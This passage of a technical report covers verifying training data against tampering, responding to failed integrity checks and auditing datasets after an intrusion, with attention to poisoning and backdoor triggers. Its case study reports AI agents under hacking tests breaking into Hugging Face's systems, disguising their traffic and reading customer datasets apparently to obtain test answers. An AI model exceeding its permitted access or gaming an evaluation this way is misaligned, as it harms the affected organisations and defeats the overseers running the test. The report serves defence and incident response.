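During training, the developer also publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a device under an auditor's control records the traffic between the machines. The auditor later picks random steps. The developer repeats those steps and produces a zero-knowledge proof that they match both the published hashes and the recorded traffic. Without the recorded traffic, a developer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place.

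Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, not counting the proofs themselves. Most of that comes from forcing the processors to give exactly the same result every time, which adds 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight graphics processors. The rest of the design is still a plan, published in June 2026. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and include many of the largest current models.

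### Attested hardware

NSA and its partners recommend processing data in secure enclaves, which can also provide evidence about a training run. These enclaves are trusted execution environments, like the one in Atlas, and they produce a signed statement of which software is running, called an attestation. If the training program hashes every record it reads and the attestation includes the resulting hash, an outsider can compare that hash with the dataset's published commitment.

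Akgül and colleagues object that protected hardware alone can't settle which data a run used, which is true if the hardware's statement covers only the software. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system addresses the objection by including the data, settings and outputs in the statement. It runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 graphics processors and adds less than 11% to the time of common operations.

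Other measurements of the overhead vary widely. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that training on four graphics processors took 8.68 times as long on average with protection as without it. For the language model GPT-2-XL, it took 41.6 times as long, or about three times as long after tuning. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured an overhead of only 10–13% on eight newer processors, with models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters.

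In both studies, most of the delay came from encrypting the traffic between processors. The newer hardware probably explains much of the improvement, though the models and software also differed. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in a low figure, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. Attestation itself is quick, at about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* (2026).

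All eight of those processors were in one computer, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between computers. Spoczynski and colleagues left coordinating several protected machines to future work. The overhead for a run on thousands of processors is therefore unknown. For organisations with older graphics processors, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the model in a protected part of the main processor. Ordinary graphics processors do the heavy computation, and the protected part repeats a random sample of it.

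| Method | Largest model tested | Extra cost | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | From 1.3% of computing | That few examples are false |
| Replay of segments (Nguyen and colleagues) | 500,000 | 1.5–2.3 retrainings | The verifier |
| Signed record with replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | A hidden program on the trainer's computer |
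| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the step | The mathematics and the published commitments |
| Attested hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion | 10–13% more time | The chip makers and the training program |

Attested hardware is the most practical choice for a company that hires an outside firm to train its model. It is available now and checks every record, so it doesn't matter whether an attacker spreads 250 documents over the run or puts them all in one update. The company has to trust Intel and NVIDIA, and also has to consider who can reach the machines, because Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks such as attaching a device to the memory. An electricity company that trains a fault detector on its own computers, for its own use, doesn't need any of these proofs and can hash each file as it loads.

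## When a failed check should stop training

When a database fails its certificate check, NSA and its partners advise aborting the training run and auditing the whole database, whatever the cause. The main argument for this is that nobody yet knows how far the change extends, and an intruder may still have access. Even a small change could matter, since 48 false labels were enough in Dahme's experiment. If the run hasn't started, waiting only leaves some machines idle. A fixed rule also makes it harder for an intruder to fool a tired engineer by disguising an attack as a disk fault.

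But many failures are disk faults or other mundane errors, and large datasets have them regularly. Suppose each file has a one-in-a-billion chance of damage in a given year. A team with 10,000 photographs then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding any damage that year, but a team with 100 million has a chance of nearly 1 in 10.

People also stop responding to alarms that are usually false. The certificate authority DigiCert lost a public certificate log in March 2025 after the log's database became too slow. The company's account, *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025), says that staff received alerts from 20 March but did nothing until 31 March, and lists "alert fatigue" among the likely reasons, along with poor training and unclear ownership. A check that regularly stops a training run gives people a much stronger reason to switch it off than those alerts did, because the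 alerts blocked nobody's work. The rule also lets anyone who can damage a single file stop a company's training whenever they like.

For general security practice, the agencies refer readers to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which is more flexible. One control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SI-7(5) Automated Response To Integrity Violations*, lets an organisation choose between shutting a system down, restarting it and taking other measures, and the choice can differ by type of information. Under another control, in *IR-4 Incident Handling*, organisations consider whether an automatic shutdown conflicts with their need to keep operating.

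NIST (2026) has proposed applying the first of these controls to AI systems, along with another that requires a planned response to each kind of failure. One of the proposal's two example users predicts equipment failures from sensor data, much like the electricity company with its fault detector. The proposal is only an outline, and the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed nothing newer in October 2026.

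### Faults that look like attacks

The best evidence on how often a failed check means an attack comes from Certificate Transparency, whose logs use the same kind of tree. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log. Only one came from a security compromise. Two came from cosmic rays, and most of the rest came from software design, slow databases and configuration mistakes. Ayer, who runs a program that monitors these logs, observes that checks meant to catch malicious operators have in practice caught innocent mistakes.

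In the only case that involved a compromise, DigiCert (2020) shut down a log because an intruder might have obtained its signing key, but did not believe that anyone had used the key improperly.

One in 23 is about 4%, though with so few cases the true share could be as high as 22%. The share may also differ for training data, because an insider who tampers with a company's private dataset is less likely to be caught than someone who tampers with a public log. Outsiders watch those logs constantly, so anyone who tampers with one can expect to get caught.

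Several innocent causes would produce a failed check in a training database:

- Storage corruption. In April 2026, the certificate authority Sectigo found that one of its logs could not return a certain range of entries. According to Stradling (2026), in *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair*, the fault was in the index that the database used to find them, and rebuilding it took almost 23 hours. A training job would have reported missing records.
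- Interrupted writes. Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, describes a log that failed to write parts of its tree to storage. The program tried to reload its last good state, mishandled the error when that failed too, and carried on with the parts missing. Cloudflare's own monitor detected the problem but alerted no one.
- Re-encoding. In January 2023, GitHub updated the software that packs source code for download. GitHub's *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes* (2023) explains that the files inside were identical, but slightly different compression changed every archive's hash, and many users' programs refused to proceed. The makers of Bazel (2023), a tool for building software that checks downloads against a recorded hash, had recommended using these archives because they believed the hashes would stay the same.
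- Migration. Let's Encrypt moved a log to a new database in December 2021. More than three months later, Gable (2022), in *Oak 2022*, reported that the move had left a few entries with timestamps that were days or weeks too late.
- Lost entries. The certificate authority Certainly (2026) lost audit entries for 5,868 certificates because its logging system could not keep up with 280 to 360 new certificates a second. All but one came from a load test. A script that crops a million photographs overnight could lose entries in the same way.
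- Lapsed certificates. In May 2019, a certificate that Mozilla used to sign Firefox add-ons expired, and the browser disabled working add-ons for most of its users.

A data team can prevent some of these failures. If the manifest has a hash for every file inside an archive as well as for the archive itself, the team can quickly show that recompression did not change the files. To avoid losing entries, the labelling tool should report success only after the new entry is in the tree, as newer certificate logs do. Older logs reply first and add the entry later, a delay that Let's Encrypt (2025) calls one of the more common causes of failure.

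### Yeti 2022

An accidental fault can still damage a log permanently. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor computed the root of the first 65,569,149 entries in Yeti 2022, one of DigiCert's certificate logs, and got a different value from the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. The certificate there was intact, but its hash was not in the tree.

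DigiCert reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before the company signed the root. Ayer tested this by flipping the 256 bits of the correct hash one at a time, and one of the resulting hashes fitted the tree. The two hashes in Ayer's message to the mailing list show that the first byte should have been b7 (in hexadecimal) but was b6.

DigiCert couldn't repair the log because it would have needed a certificate whose SHA-256 hash equalled the damaged value, and nobody can construct one. It also couldn't sign a corrected root for the same number of entries, because a log that rewrites its history also produces two different roots for the same number of entries. O'Brien (2021) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that Chrome would retire the log on 21 July, and stressed that there was no evidence of fault by DigiCert. Websites kept working because browsers already required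 every certificate to be in more than one log.

An earlier failure, in a log called Nimbus 2018, was repairable. The tree was right but the log was returning the wrong entries, so the operator only had to return the right ones.

The same distinction applies to training data. If a disk fault damages image 0417 but the tree is sound, the team can restore a copy and use the signed hash to prove that it matches the original. If a wrong hash gets into the tree before the data manager signs the root, all the photographs may be intact, yet every future check will fail. The audit that the agencies require would find no modified data, but the next run would still abort. The team would have to start a new log, with the old root and a signed explanation as its first entry. A second signer who recomputes the root from the data on another machine would have caught the wrong hash before it became permanent.

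The number of bits that differ between the stored and recomputed hashes helps the team diagnose a failed check. Editing a record changes about half of the 256 bits in its hash, so a stored hash that is wrong by one bit almost certainly doesn't come from an edited record, though an intruder could have flipped that bit to stop the training. If the damage is instead a single flipped bit in the photograph, the team can recover the original by flipping each bit of the file in turn until the hash matches. For a 500-kilobyte photograph, which has 4 million bits, this means hashing at most 2 terabytes, which takes about 33 minutes on one core at 1 gigabyte a second.

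Restoring from a copy is easier, if the copy survives. DigiCert destroyed the log's successor, Yeti 2022-2, in September 2022. *Yeti CT log database issue* (Rowley, 2022) reports that staff setting up new servers accidentally ran a delete command on all the old ones as well. DigiCert saved its logs for later years, but one of them had lost five certificates.

### Stop, hold, or leave files out

A team can respond to a failed check in three ways. It can stop, which means cancelling the run, releasing the machines and starting an audit. It can hold, which means keeping the machines reserved for a fixed number of hours while someone looks for the cause. Or it can continue training with only the files that passed.

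| Failure | What it shows | Possible innocent cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered root or inconsistent history | Something that an earlier signature covered has changed, and nobody knows how much | A flipped bit in a stored hash; a test system that writes to the real log | Stop and audit |
| Invalid signature | The message or the signature changed after signing, or a different key made it | A damaged signature file | Hold and fetch the second copy of the signature; stop if that fails too |
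| Unknown signer | Someone outside the approved list signed the data | A new employee whom nobody added to the list | Hold until two approved signers have checked the changes and added the person; otherwise stop |
| Expired certificate | Nothing wrong, if a trusted date shows that the signature came before the expiry | A forgotten renewal | Go on if there is such a date; otherwise hold, compare the data with an independent copy, and sign again |
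| Mismatch in a few files | Those files changed after signing, but the signed list is intact | A disk fault, an interrupted copy, re-encoding | Hold and restore copies that match; leave out the rest, up to a limit |
| Missing entry | A record or an edit has no documented history | An overloaded log | Hold for late entries, then leave out the record; stop if the missing entry was in an earlier root |
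| Verification service unreachable | Nothing about the data | An outage | Hold and try other witnesses; never count an unfinished check as a pass |

An altered root needs the strictest response, even though the one in Yeti 2022 was accidental, because the team can't tell an accident from tampering until it has compared the entries with an independent copy. Two of the failures in Ayer's list happened because operators had reused a real log's key for a test log or connected a test log to real storage. Either mistake can produce conflicting roots with valid signatures, just as a dishonest operator could.

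If a few files fail the check, the team should first read them again on a different machine. If they pass there, the fault is in the first machine's memory or cables, and the team should leave that machine out of the run.

When a service is unreachable, the problem is mostly that the team depends on other people to run it. Certificate authorities have the same problem because, as Feisty Duck points out, they can't issue a certificate without signatures from enough logs. A team can reduce the risk by accepting signatures from any three of four witnesses and by keeping a recent witnessed root on its own machines.

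### What leaving files out does to the mixture

Leaving out 48 of Dahme's 9,600 clips removes 0.5% of the dataset, but 18% of the truck clips if all 48 show trucks. If the job discards clips that fail the check and keeps training, an intruder who can't forge a hash could still remove truck clips by damaging them. The team should set a limit for each class or source, perhaps 1%, and stop training if failures exceed it in any one of them.

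Which clips fail is also informative. Trucks make up 2.7% of the clips, so if five clips fail at random, the chance that all five are trucks is 0.027⁵, or about 1 in 70 million. However, clips of one class are often stored next to each other on a disk, so a single bad patch could damage all five.

In a text dataset, leaving out files can change how much of the training text comes from each source. If a source has a share w and the job drops a fraction d of it, the new share is:

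w′ = w(1 − d) / (1 − wd)

Some programs keep w fixed instead, and then the job repeats the remaining documents 1/(1 − d) times as often.

A modest fall in a source's share of the training data can greatly reduce how much a model learns from it. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on language models trained on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographical facts when the biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. By the formula above, dropping 36% of the biography files lowers the share from 40% to 30%. Longer training didn't help when the share was too low. At a share of 20%, a 70-million-parameter model had still learned almost none of the facts after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

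Gu and colleagues explain that a model with limited capacity uses that capacity where it reduces overall error most, so it leaves out rarely repeated facts. The damage from dropping files therefore depends on what they contained. If they repeated facts that are also in other files, each of those facts becomes rarer and may fall below the frequency the model needs to learn it. If every file had its own facts, the model loses the dropped ones but sees the others as often as before.

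The shares in this experiment are much higher than usual. Wikipedia, for example, supplies less than 0.1% of the text for OLMo 2, an open language model. The threshold also falls as models get larger, so a team can't apply these numbers to its own data. But it can print each source's share before and after the removal, and treat a large change as a reason to hold training.

### Six hours or thirty days

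Suppose a team has 1,000 graphics processors at $2 an hour each. Holding them for 6 hours costs 1,000 × 2 × 6 = $12,000. If the team ignores the failure and the data spoils a 30-day run, it loses 1,000 × 2 × 720 = $1.44 million. Holding pays if:

q > 12,000 / 1,440,000 ≈ 0.8%

where q is the chance that the failure would spoil the run and that six hours of work would reveal this. One lost run costs as much as 120 holds. Ayer's 4% for attacks alone is well above the threshold, although not every attack would spoil a run.

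The threshold doesn't depend on the price of the processors, because the price appears in both costs and cancels. Prices vary a lot. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts one-year contracts for NVIDIA's H100 at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median of $5.45 for the newest processors in November 2026. At that price, holding costs $32,700 and a lost run costs $3.9 million, and the threshold is still 6/720.

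The comparison covers only two options, holding the run or ignoring the problem for 30 days. The team could also start the run and investigate at the same time. It would then lose six hours of computing only if it found something wrong, so it would spend less on computing than if it held every time. But the team may investigate less urgently once the run is under way, an altered file might compromise the program that opens it, and somebody may use a model checkpoint from the run before anyone has cleared the data. Starting early is defensible only when the failure gives no information about the data, as with an unreachable witness, and only if the job cancels itself after six hours unless someone approves it.

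The formula's largest omission is the harm a poisoned model does once people use it. A team that notices a spoiled run can train again, but a model with a hidden fault may pass its tests and stay in service for years. If the harm would come to $50 million, holding pays even when the chance of it is about 1 in 4,200. For the electricity company, this harm is the only reason to hold. If its fault detector trains in three hours on one processor, a six-hour hold costs $12 and a repeated run $6, so the formula would never recommend holding. The company should hold anyway, because a detector that misses one kind of fault could cost far more than either.

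The sum also leaves out the engineers' time and the cost of a late product. But the processors may not have to sit idle, since they can work on a different dataset that has passed its check. This matters if the hold turns into an audit, because a week of idle time costs $336,000. Releasing the processors isn't always a good alternative. In March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, short-term rentals of every type of processor had sold out, so a team that gave up its machines might have waited months to get them back.

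### A failure on day 20

A failure during a run puts work at risk that the team has already paid for. The job should pause, and the team should preserve the evidence before anyone repairs anything:

1. Finish the current update and save a model checkpoint, together with the position in the data and the state of the random number generator.
2. Turn off the automatic deletion of older model checkpoints, which many training programs use to save space.
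3. Hash the model checkpoints and store the hashes where the database's administrators can't change them.
4. List every file that the job has read since the last successful check, with the time of each reading.
5. Copy the altered files as they are.

The list of readings can save a lot of money. Suppose the check fails on day 20, and the list shows that the job first read the altered file 48 hours earlier. If the team saves the model every six hours, it can go back to a version from before that reading and lose at most 54 hours of training, or $108,000. Without the list, the team can be sure only of the model from before training began, and going back to that loses all 20 days, or $960,000. Hashing each file as the job loads it avoids both losses.

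A normal-looking loss curve (the record of the model's error during training) is not a good reason to continue, because some damage doesn't show up in it. In silent data corruption, faulty hardware gives wrong results without reporting an error. *TrainSDC* (2026) explains that the damage may appear only later as a sudden rise in the loss, or may stay hidden while it makes the final model worse. The faults that cause the largest immediate jump aren't always the most harmful, since some errors fade as training continues and others persist. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes these faults as infrequent but notes that one can disrupt a run. These faults happen in the processors, so a hash check on the files won't detect them. Deliberate poisoning is even less likely to show up in the curve. The team can't rely on the remaining ten days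 of training to undo the damage, because further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Some models never finish training. A company may, for example, update its fault detector every night with new sensor readings. The agencies want new data and user feedback to meet the same security standards as the original training data. Pausing these updates is easy when a check fails. The company keeps yesterday's model in service, queues the new readings, and updates again when the check passes. The pause can't last forever, because operating conditions gradually change, but a week-old model is usually almost as good as an updated one.

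The bigger risk with continual training is that every update after a bad one builds on it. If the company discovers on night 130 that the data from night 100 was false, it has to return to the model from night 99 and repeat 31 updates with the corrected data. It can do this only if it saved the model every night, along with the root of the data behind each update.

### Who may override the check

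Sometimes a team will have a good reason to train despite a failed check, and if there is no official way to do so, somebody will comment out the line of code that runs the check. The input validation control in SP 800-53 is a suitable model. It restricts manual overrides to named people and requires an audit of every use. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, reproduces this control.

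Two people should have to approve an override, one responsible for security and one responsible for the model. Neither should have signed the data, since an insider who had altered it could otherwise approve the exception as well. The engineer whose deadline depends on the run shouldn't be an approver either. If the root has been altered or the history is inconsistent, nobody should be able to override the check until the audit is complete.

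The override gets its own log entry, which lists the failed root, the type of failure, the files involved, the reason, both signatures and the run it applies to. If the log itself failed, the team should write the entry to the run's record and send a copy to its auditor. Anyone who later investigates or buys the model needs to know that it trained on unverified data. The entries also show where the check needs repair. If nine of ten overrides are for expired certificates, the company has a problem with renewals, and fixing it will give people fewer excuses to ignore the check.

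An override should apply to one run only and should never change the last accepted root. Otherwise the next run will compare the database with its altered state, and the check will pass.

### Before training resumes

The most important condition for resuming training is that the team has found and removed the cause of the failure. Repairing the visible damage isn't enough. Sectigo first blamed the corrupted index on a recent outage and rebuilt the index, but eleven days later the new one was corrupt too. It then suspected the hardware and moved the log to a different machine, and the errors stopped without another rebuild. In March 2025, DigiCert restarted two failing logs at least eight times in a week, but the errors kept coming back, and it closed both logs without having found what triggered them.

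A team should resume only when it can answer yes to all of these questions:

- Does evidence support the cause, and has the team replaced the faulty part, fixed the software or revoked the key?
- Does the full check pass on a machine that had no part in the failure, starting from the last good root (the most recent signed root that independent evidence shows to be sound)?
- Has the team listed every model and model checkpoint that may have trained on the affected data, and taken them out of use?
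- Has someone other than the person who made the repair signed a record of all this?

If the team never finds the cause, it can still resume training after replacing everything that could contain the cause. That means new machines, new keys, freshly installed software, and copies of the data that match the last good root.

The order of these steps matters more for training than for an ordinary log. Yang (2025) reports in *TrustAsia CT log hetu2027 suspending submissions certificate* that when the certificate authority TrustAsia had trouble with a log in December 2025, it stopped taking new entries, found the cause, and began to reopen the log gradually while still testing. A week later it announced that it had examined the tree and found no corruption so far. This order was reasonable for a log, because TrustAsia could have closed it again if the tree turned out to be damaged. A training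 team should examine the whole tree before it resumes, because the only way to remove a bad record from a model is to return to an earlier checkpoint.

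## Auditing the database after a failed check or an intrusion

Examining the tree is only part of the audit that NSA and its partners want after a failed check. An organisation that discovers an intruder in its network needs the same audit even if all its checks have passed. The agencies list no steps, but a workable order is:

1. Stop all writing to the database and preserve the evidence.
2. Find the last good root, using copies that the intruder could not reach.
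3. Locate the records that no longer match it.
4. List every entry added since that root, by signer and time.
5. Examine the keys and the access logs.
6. Classify each change as authorised, faulty or hostile.
7. Restore altered records, and quarantine any that nobody can explain.
8. Sign a new root with keys that the intruder never had.
9. Find the models that trained on the changes, and report.

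The team has to withdraw write access from scheduled jobs as well as from people, because a nightly script that deletes old versions or logs can destroy more evidence than the intruder did. The team then takes a read-only snapshot from an account that had no part in the failure, hashes it, and sends the hash to its outside auditor, so that it can later show that it hasn't edited the evidence. After that, everyone works on copies. The team starts with the access logs, because many cloud services keep them for only about 90 days.

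### Which root is the last good one

If the outside auditor holds 365 nightly roots, one pass through the stored records can test them all. A program rebuilds the tree from the records and, at each night's number of entries, compares the root so far with the auditor's. If the root for night 211 matches and the one for night 212 does not, the records up to night 211 are intact and the earliest altered record arrived between those two nights. Later records may have changed too.

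The result shows where the damage starts in the log, but not when it happened, because an intruder could alter an August record the following March. To find out when the change happened, the team needs other evidence, such as the last full check that passed or the storage provider's logs.

A mismatch also doesn't make the auditor's roots bad. If an intruder rewrote old files but added no entries, last night's root is still sound, and the team only has to find data that fits it. A root is suspect when somebody may have signed false entries beneath it. In that case, the last good root is the latest one with

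t_root < t_first

where t_first is the earliest time at which the intruder could have added or signed an entry. Setting t_first too late leaves false entries in the trusted part of the log. Setting it a week too early only gives the auditors another week of entries to read.

### From a wrong root to the wrong records

To find out which records changed, the auditor needs a trusted copy of the tree's other hashes as well as the root. In the example with eight entries, where someone altered d5, she first compares the two hashes below the root with their trusted copies. N0-3 matches, so she can ignore the first four records. N4-7 differs, so she goes down to N45, which differs, and N67, which matches. Below N45, L4 matches and L5 differs, so after six comparisons she knows that d5 is the altered record.

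For k changed records among N, the number of comparisons is roughly:

k · log₂ N

Finding 48 changed records in a billion takes about 48 × 30 = 1,440 hash comparisons. Checking both hashes at every branch can double that number, but it falls when changed records share branches. If all 48 records are next to each other, as they might be after a disk fault, the auditor finds only about 120 hashes that differ.

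Descending the trees saves little time when both are on one machine. The team must still hash every stored record to build the current tree, and comparing a billion pairs of hashes directly then takes seconds. The descent is most useful when an outside party holds the trusted tree, because that party then has to send about 90 kilobytes of hashes instead of 32 gigabytes.

Storing a complete tree for a billion records outside the company takes 64 gigabytes. Storing only one level, with about a million hashes (2²⁰), takes 34 megabytes. Each hash covers about 950 records, so the 48 changes would lie in at most 48 groups, or about 46,000 records, which the team can compare with a backup.

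If nobody kept any part of the tree, the team has to compare every record with a backup. Reading 50 terabytes at 1 gigabyte a second takes about 14 hours. The team should also compute the backup's root and check it against the signed root, because otherwise they can't tell which copy is wrong when the two differ.

The descent assumes that every record is still in its old position. If an intruder removed an entry from the middle, every later one has moved up one place, and nearly every hash after the gap will differ. The auditor should then compare the two lists of leaf hashes with a file-comparison program such as diff, which can recognise a missing line.

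If the team has neither a tree nor a backup, it can still try to guess which labels were changed. Dahme's dataset had about 9,600 clips in six classes, so there are 48,000 ways to change one label. A program can try them all and check whether the root matches in well under a second. Two changed labels allow about 1.2 billion combinations, which would take perhaps half a minute on a graphics card. Three would take more than a week, and 48 would be infeasible.

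### When every signature is valid

Nothing in the tree looks wrong if the intruder had a genuine key or an authorised person was dishonest. Somebody then has to judge the content of the entries, and the cryptography can only reduce how many they have to read.

Suppose someone stole an annotator's key at some unknown point in the past three weeks. If she makes 200 corrections a day, the log contains 3,000 corrections under her name for those 15 working days. Looking at each corrected photograph for ten seconds would take a little over eight hours, compared with about 2,800 hours for a million photographs.

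If the annotator is honest, she can go through the list and mark the corrections she remembers making, while the team compares the times of the entries with the labelling tool's records of when she was logged in. If she may be the culprit, the team can't rely on her, and the period under suspicion starts with her first entry, which could be years ago.

Reviewers should see each photograph without its label, its history or the annotator's name, and say what the vehicle is. A reviewer who errs on 2% of photographs would wrongly reject about 60 of the honest corrections, more than the 48 false labels in Dahme's attack. If two reviewers work separately and make independent errors, they will both wrongly reject only about one correction in 3,000. In practice their errors will cluster on the same blurred photographs, which need a third opinion anyway.

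Auditors can use patterns in the corrections to decide what to read first. If 5% of other annotators' corrections change "truck" to "car", an annotator with 60 corrections should have about three of that kind. If she has 48, an auditor should ask why, though there may be an innocent reason, such as her manager having told her to check the truck labels.

Text is harder to audit because one person can't read a million new documents. But if a backdoor depends on a fixed phrase, the poisoned documents all have to contain it, so a program can search for it by listing phrases that occur in hundreds of one signer's documents and nowhere earlier in the log. An attacker can defeat this search by choosing an ordinary phrase or a behaviour that doesn't need one.

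The team also lists every key that could sign entries or write to the database, with the time and machine of each use. Some hardware devices count the signatures they make. If the data manager's device has made 214 signatures and the team can find only 209, somebody may be keeping the other five to use later. The team should treat any key that an intruder could have read as stolen, even if no log records its use.

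### Classifying and repairing the changes

| Class | Typical evidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | The signer confirms the change, and the content is right | Keep it; have the signer sign again if the old key is suspect |
| Faulty | A disk error, an interrupted copy, or a script that someone ran with the wrong settings | Restore a matching copy, or correct the mistake in a new entry |
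| Hostile | The intruder's session made it, or false content forms a pattern | Reverse it and quarantine the record |
| Unexplained | None of the above | Leave the record out of training until somebody can explain it |

The repair depends on whether the change is in the log. If an intruder rewrote a stored file, the team can check the restored copy against the signed hash, as it would after a disk fault. If the intruder signed a false correction, the team can't use a hash to determine the right label. The team corrects the label in a new entry, which keeps the log consistent with the last good root, so outsiders can verify that the repair changed nothing else.

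The team should store quarantined records where no training job can read them. Deleting them would be a mistake, unless the law requires it, because the team will need them to test its models.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

The largest recent test of such an audit took place at Hugging Face, which hosts public datasets and models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems. An intruder there might have altered data that many other organisations train on.

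Hugging Face published its first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users run on the site). It also said the company had verified its published packages and container images (ready-made bundles of software) and found them clean. The investigation was not over, and Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* said more cautiously that the company had "yet to find evidence" of tampering.

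Hugging Face published the details on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions by matching the company's logs with those from an outside machine the agents had used. They concluded that the agents had accessed the content of five customer datasets, apparently because these seemed to contain answers to the test, and that no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

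The Italian IT company noze lists the evidence behind several of these conclusions in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026):

| What the company checked | Finding | What would make the finding wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published packages and container images | They match their expected hashes | An intruder who could also change the list of expected hashes |
| Source code | No unauthorised changes, although the agents had obtained write access | A reviewer who mistook a hostile change for a colleague's |
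| An internal database | The agents read it but never wrote to it | A write that the logs did not record |
| Public models and datasets | No evidence of tampering | An alteration that left no trace in the logs |

The packages have the strongest evidence, because the company could compare their hashes. The other findings depend on how well the investigators searched. If p is the chance of tampering before the search, and d the chance that the search would have found it, the chance that remains after an empty search is:

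P = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p, the chance that the data was altered, is 10% before a search. If the search finds nothing, that chance falls to 1.1% if the search would detect nine out of ten alterations, and to 5.3% if it would detect half. If nobody searched, "no evidence of tampering" is true, but the chance is still 10%. Comparing files with trusted old hashes makes d, the chance of detecting an alteration, practically 1 for every file compared.

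The agents had disguised their traffic, and according to noze, a simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators eventually found. A team that stopped there could have made the same public statement on much weaker evidence. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls the company's conclusions "bounded findings" and points out that the finding about the database covers only the machines that investigators examined.

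The agents' apparent motive also lowers p. Both companies believe that the agents wanted the answers to a test, and altering other people's datasets would not have helped them. This reasoning does not apply to an intruder who comes to poison data.

Users can answer part of the question themselves. Hugging Face keeps each dataset in a Git repository, so a team that recorded a dataset's version identifier before 9 July can download that version again and compare it with its own signed copy. A team that always fetched the latest version and kept no hashes has to rely on the company's account.

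### Rebuilding instead of explaining

Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which cites a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The agents had left pieces of test code throughout its systems, and staff could not tell these from genuine rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). They therefore rebuilt wherever there was any doubt, without trying to determine whether each machine was compromised.

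Rob Lee, who helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), argues on the website of the training organisation SANS that rebuilding is better than trying to reconstruct an attack from evidence the attacker may have partly invented. The alliance's page for the report lists replaceable infrastructure among the measures that worked, along with changing credentials on a large scale and using AI to reconstruct the timeline.

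A data team can follow the same rule by going back to the last good root and discarding everything since. This is the right choice if the later entries came from scripts, because the team can rerun them on clean machines. Discarding three weeks of annotators' corrections would waste more work. As a compromise, the team can keep the corrections out of training and return each one to the dataset once its annotator has confirmed and signed it again.

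Before wiping a machine, the team should copy its disk. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance* recommends testing rapid recovery from clean images and setting a standard for keeping evidence. These goals can conflict because copying the disk delays recovery.

When Hugging Face's staff gave the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so the company used an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. A team that asks a commercial model to sort through suspected poison may get the same refusals if the documents contain harmful instructions, so it should test a local model in advance.

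### What to put in the report

Hugging Face and OpenAI corrected their accounts several times. Hugging Face clarified, for example, that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days and that the agents spent about two and a half of those inside its systems. Dubach regards such dated corrections as a strength and suggests labeling each claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. An audit report on training data could use the same labels. "The log contains 48 false corrections under this key" would be confirmed, "the thief wanted the model to miss trucks" would be assessed, and whether the thief copied the dataset may stay unknown.

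Dubach also distinguishes between access, modification and publication, which reassuring statements tend to conflate. In this case, the agents had write access to some source code, and the company found no unauthorised change to it. A reader told only that no such change was found may assume that the code was never at risk.

The report should state who did the audit. Outside forensic specialists helped Hugging Face, but after the timeline came out, noze observed that no independent party had confirmed the findings. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August 2026, but it examined the agents' behaviour, not the state of Hugging Face's datasets.

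### Which models trained on the change

Each run's record includes the root and the number of entries, so it is easy to trace which runs used a false correction that someone signed. If entries are numbered from 0, a false correction at entry e is in every dataset version with more than e entries. Every run on those versions used it, unless a later entry had already replaced it.

The record is less helpful if an intruder altered a stored file without touching the log, because a run may have recorded the right root and then read the altered file. The team can rule out only the runs that hashed each file as they loaded it. The team has to suspect every other run that read the file between the last proof that it was intact and the day someone noticed the change.

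The search then extends to anything derived from the affected models, including fine-tuned versions, smaller models trained on their answers, and datasets that contain text they generated.

Rolling back to a model checkpoint from before the change works well if the change happened during the run. If the poison was there from the start, there is seldom a clean model checkpoint to return to. When a program reads N records in random order and k of them are poisoned, it meets the first after an average of

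(N + 1) / (k + 1)

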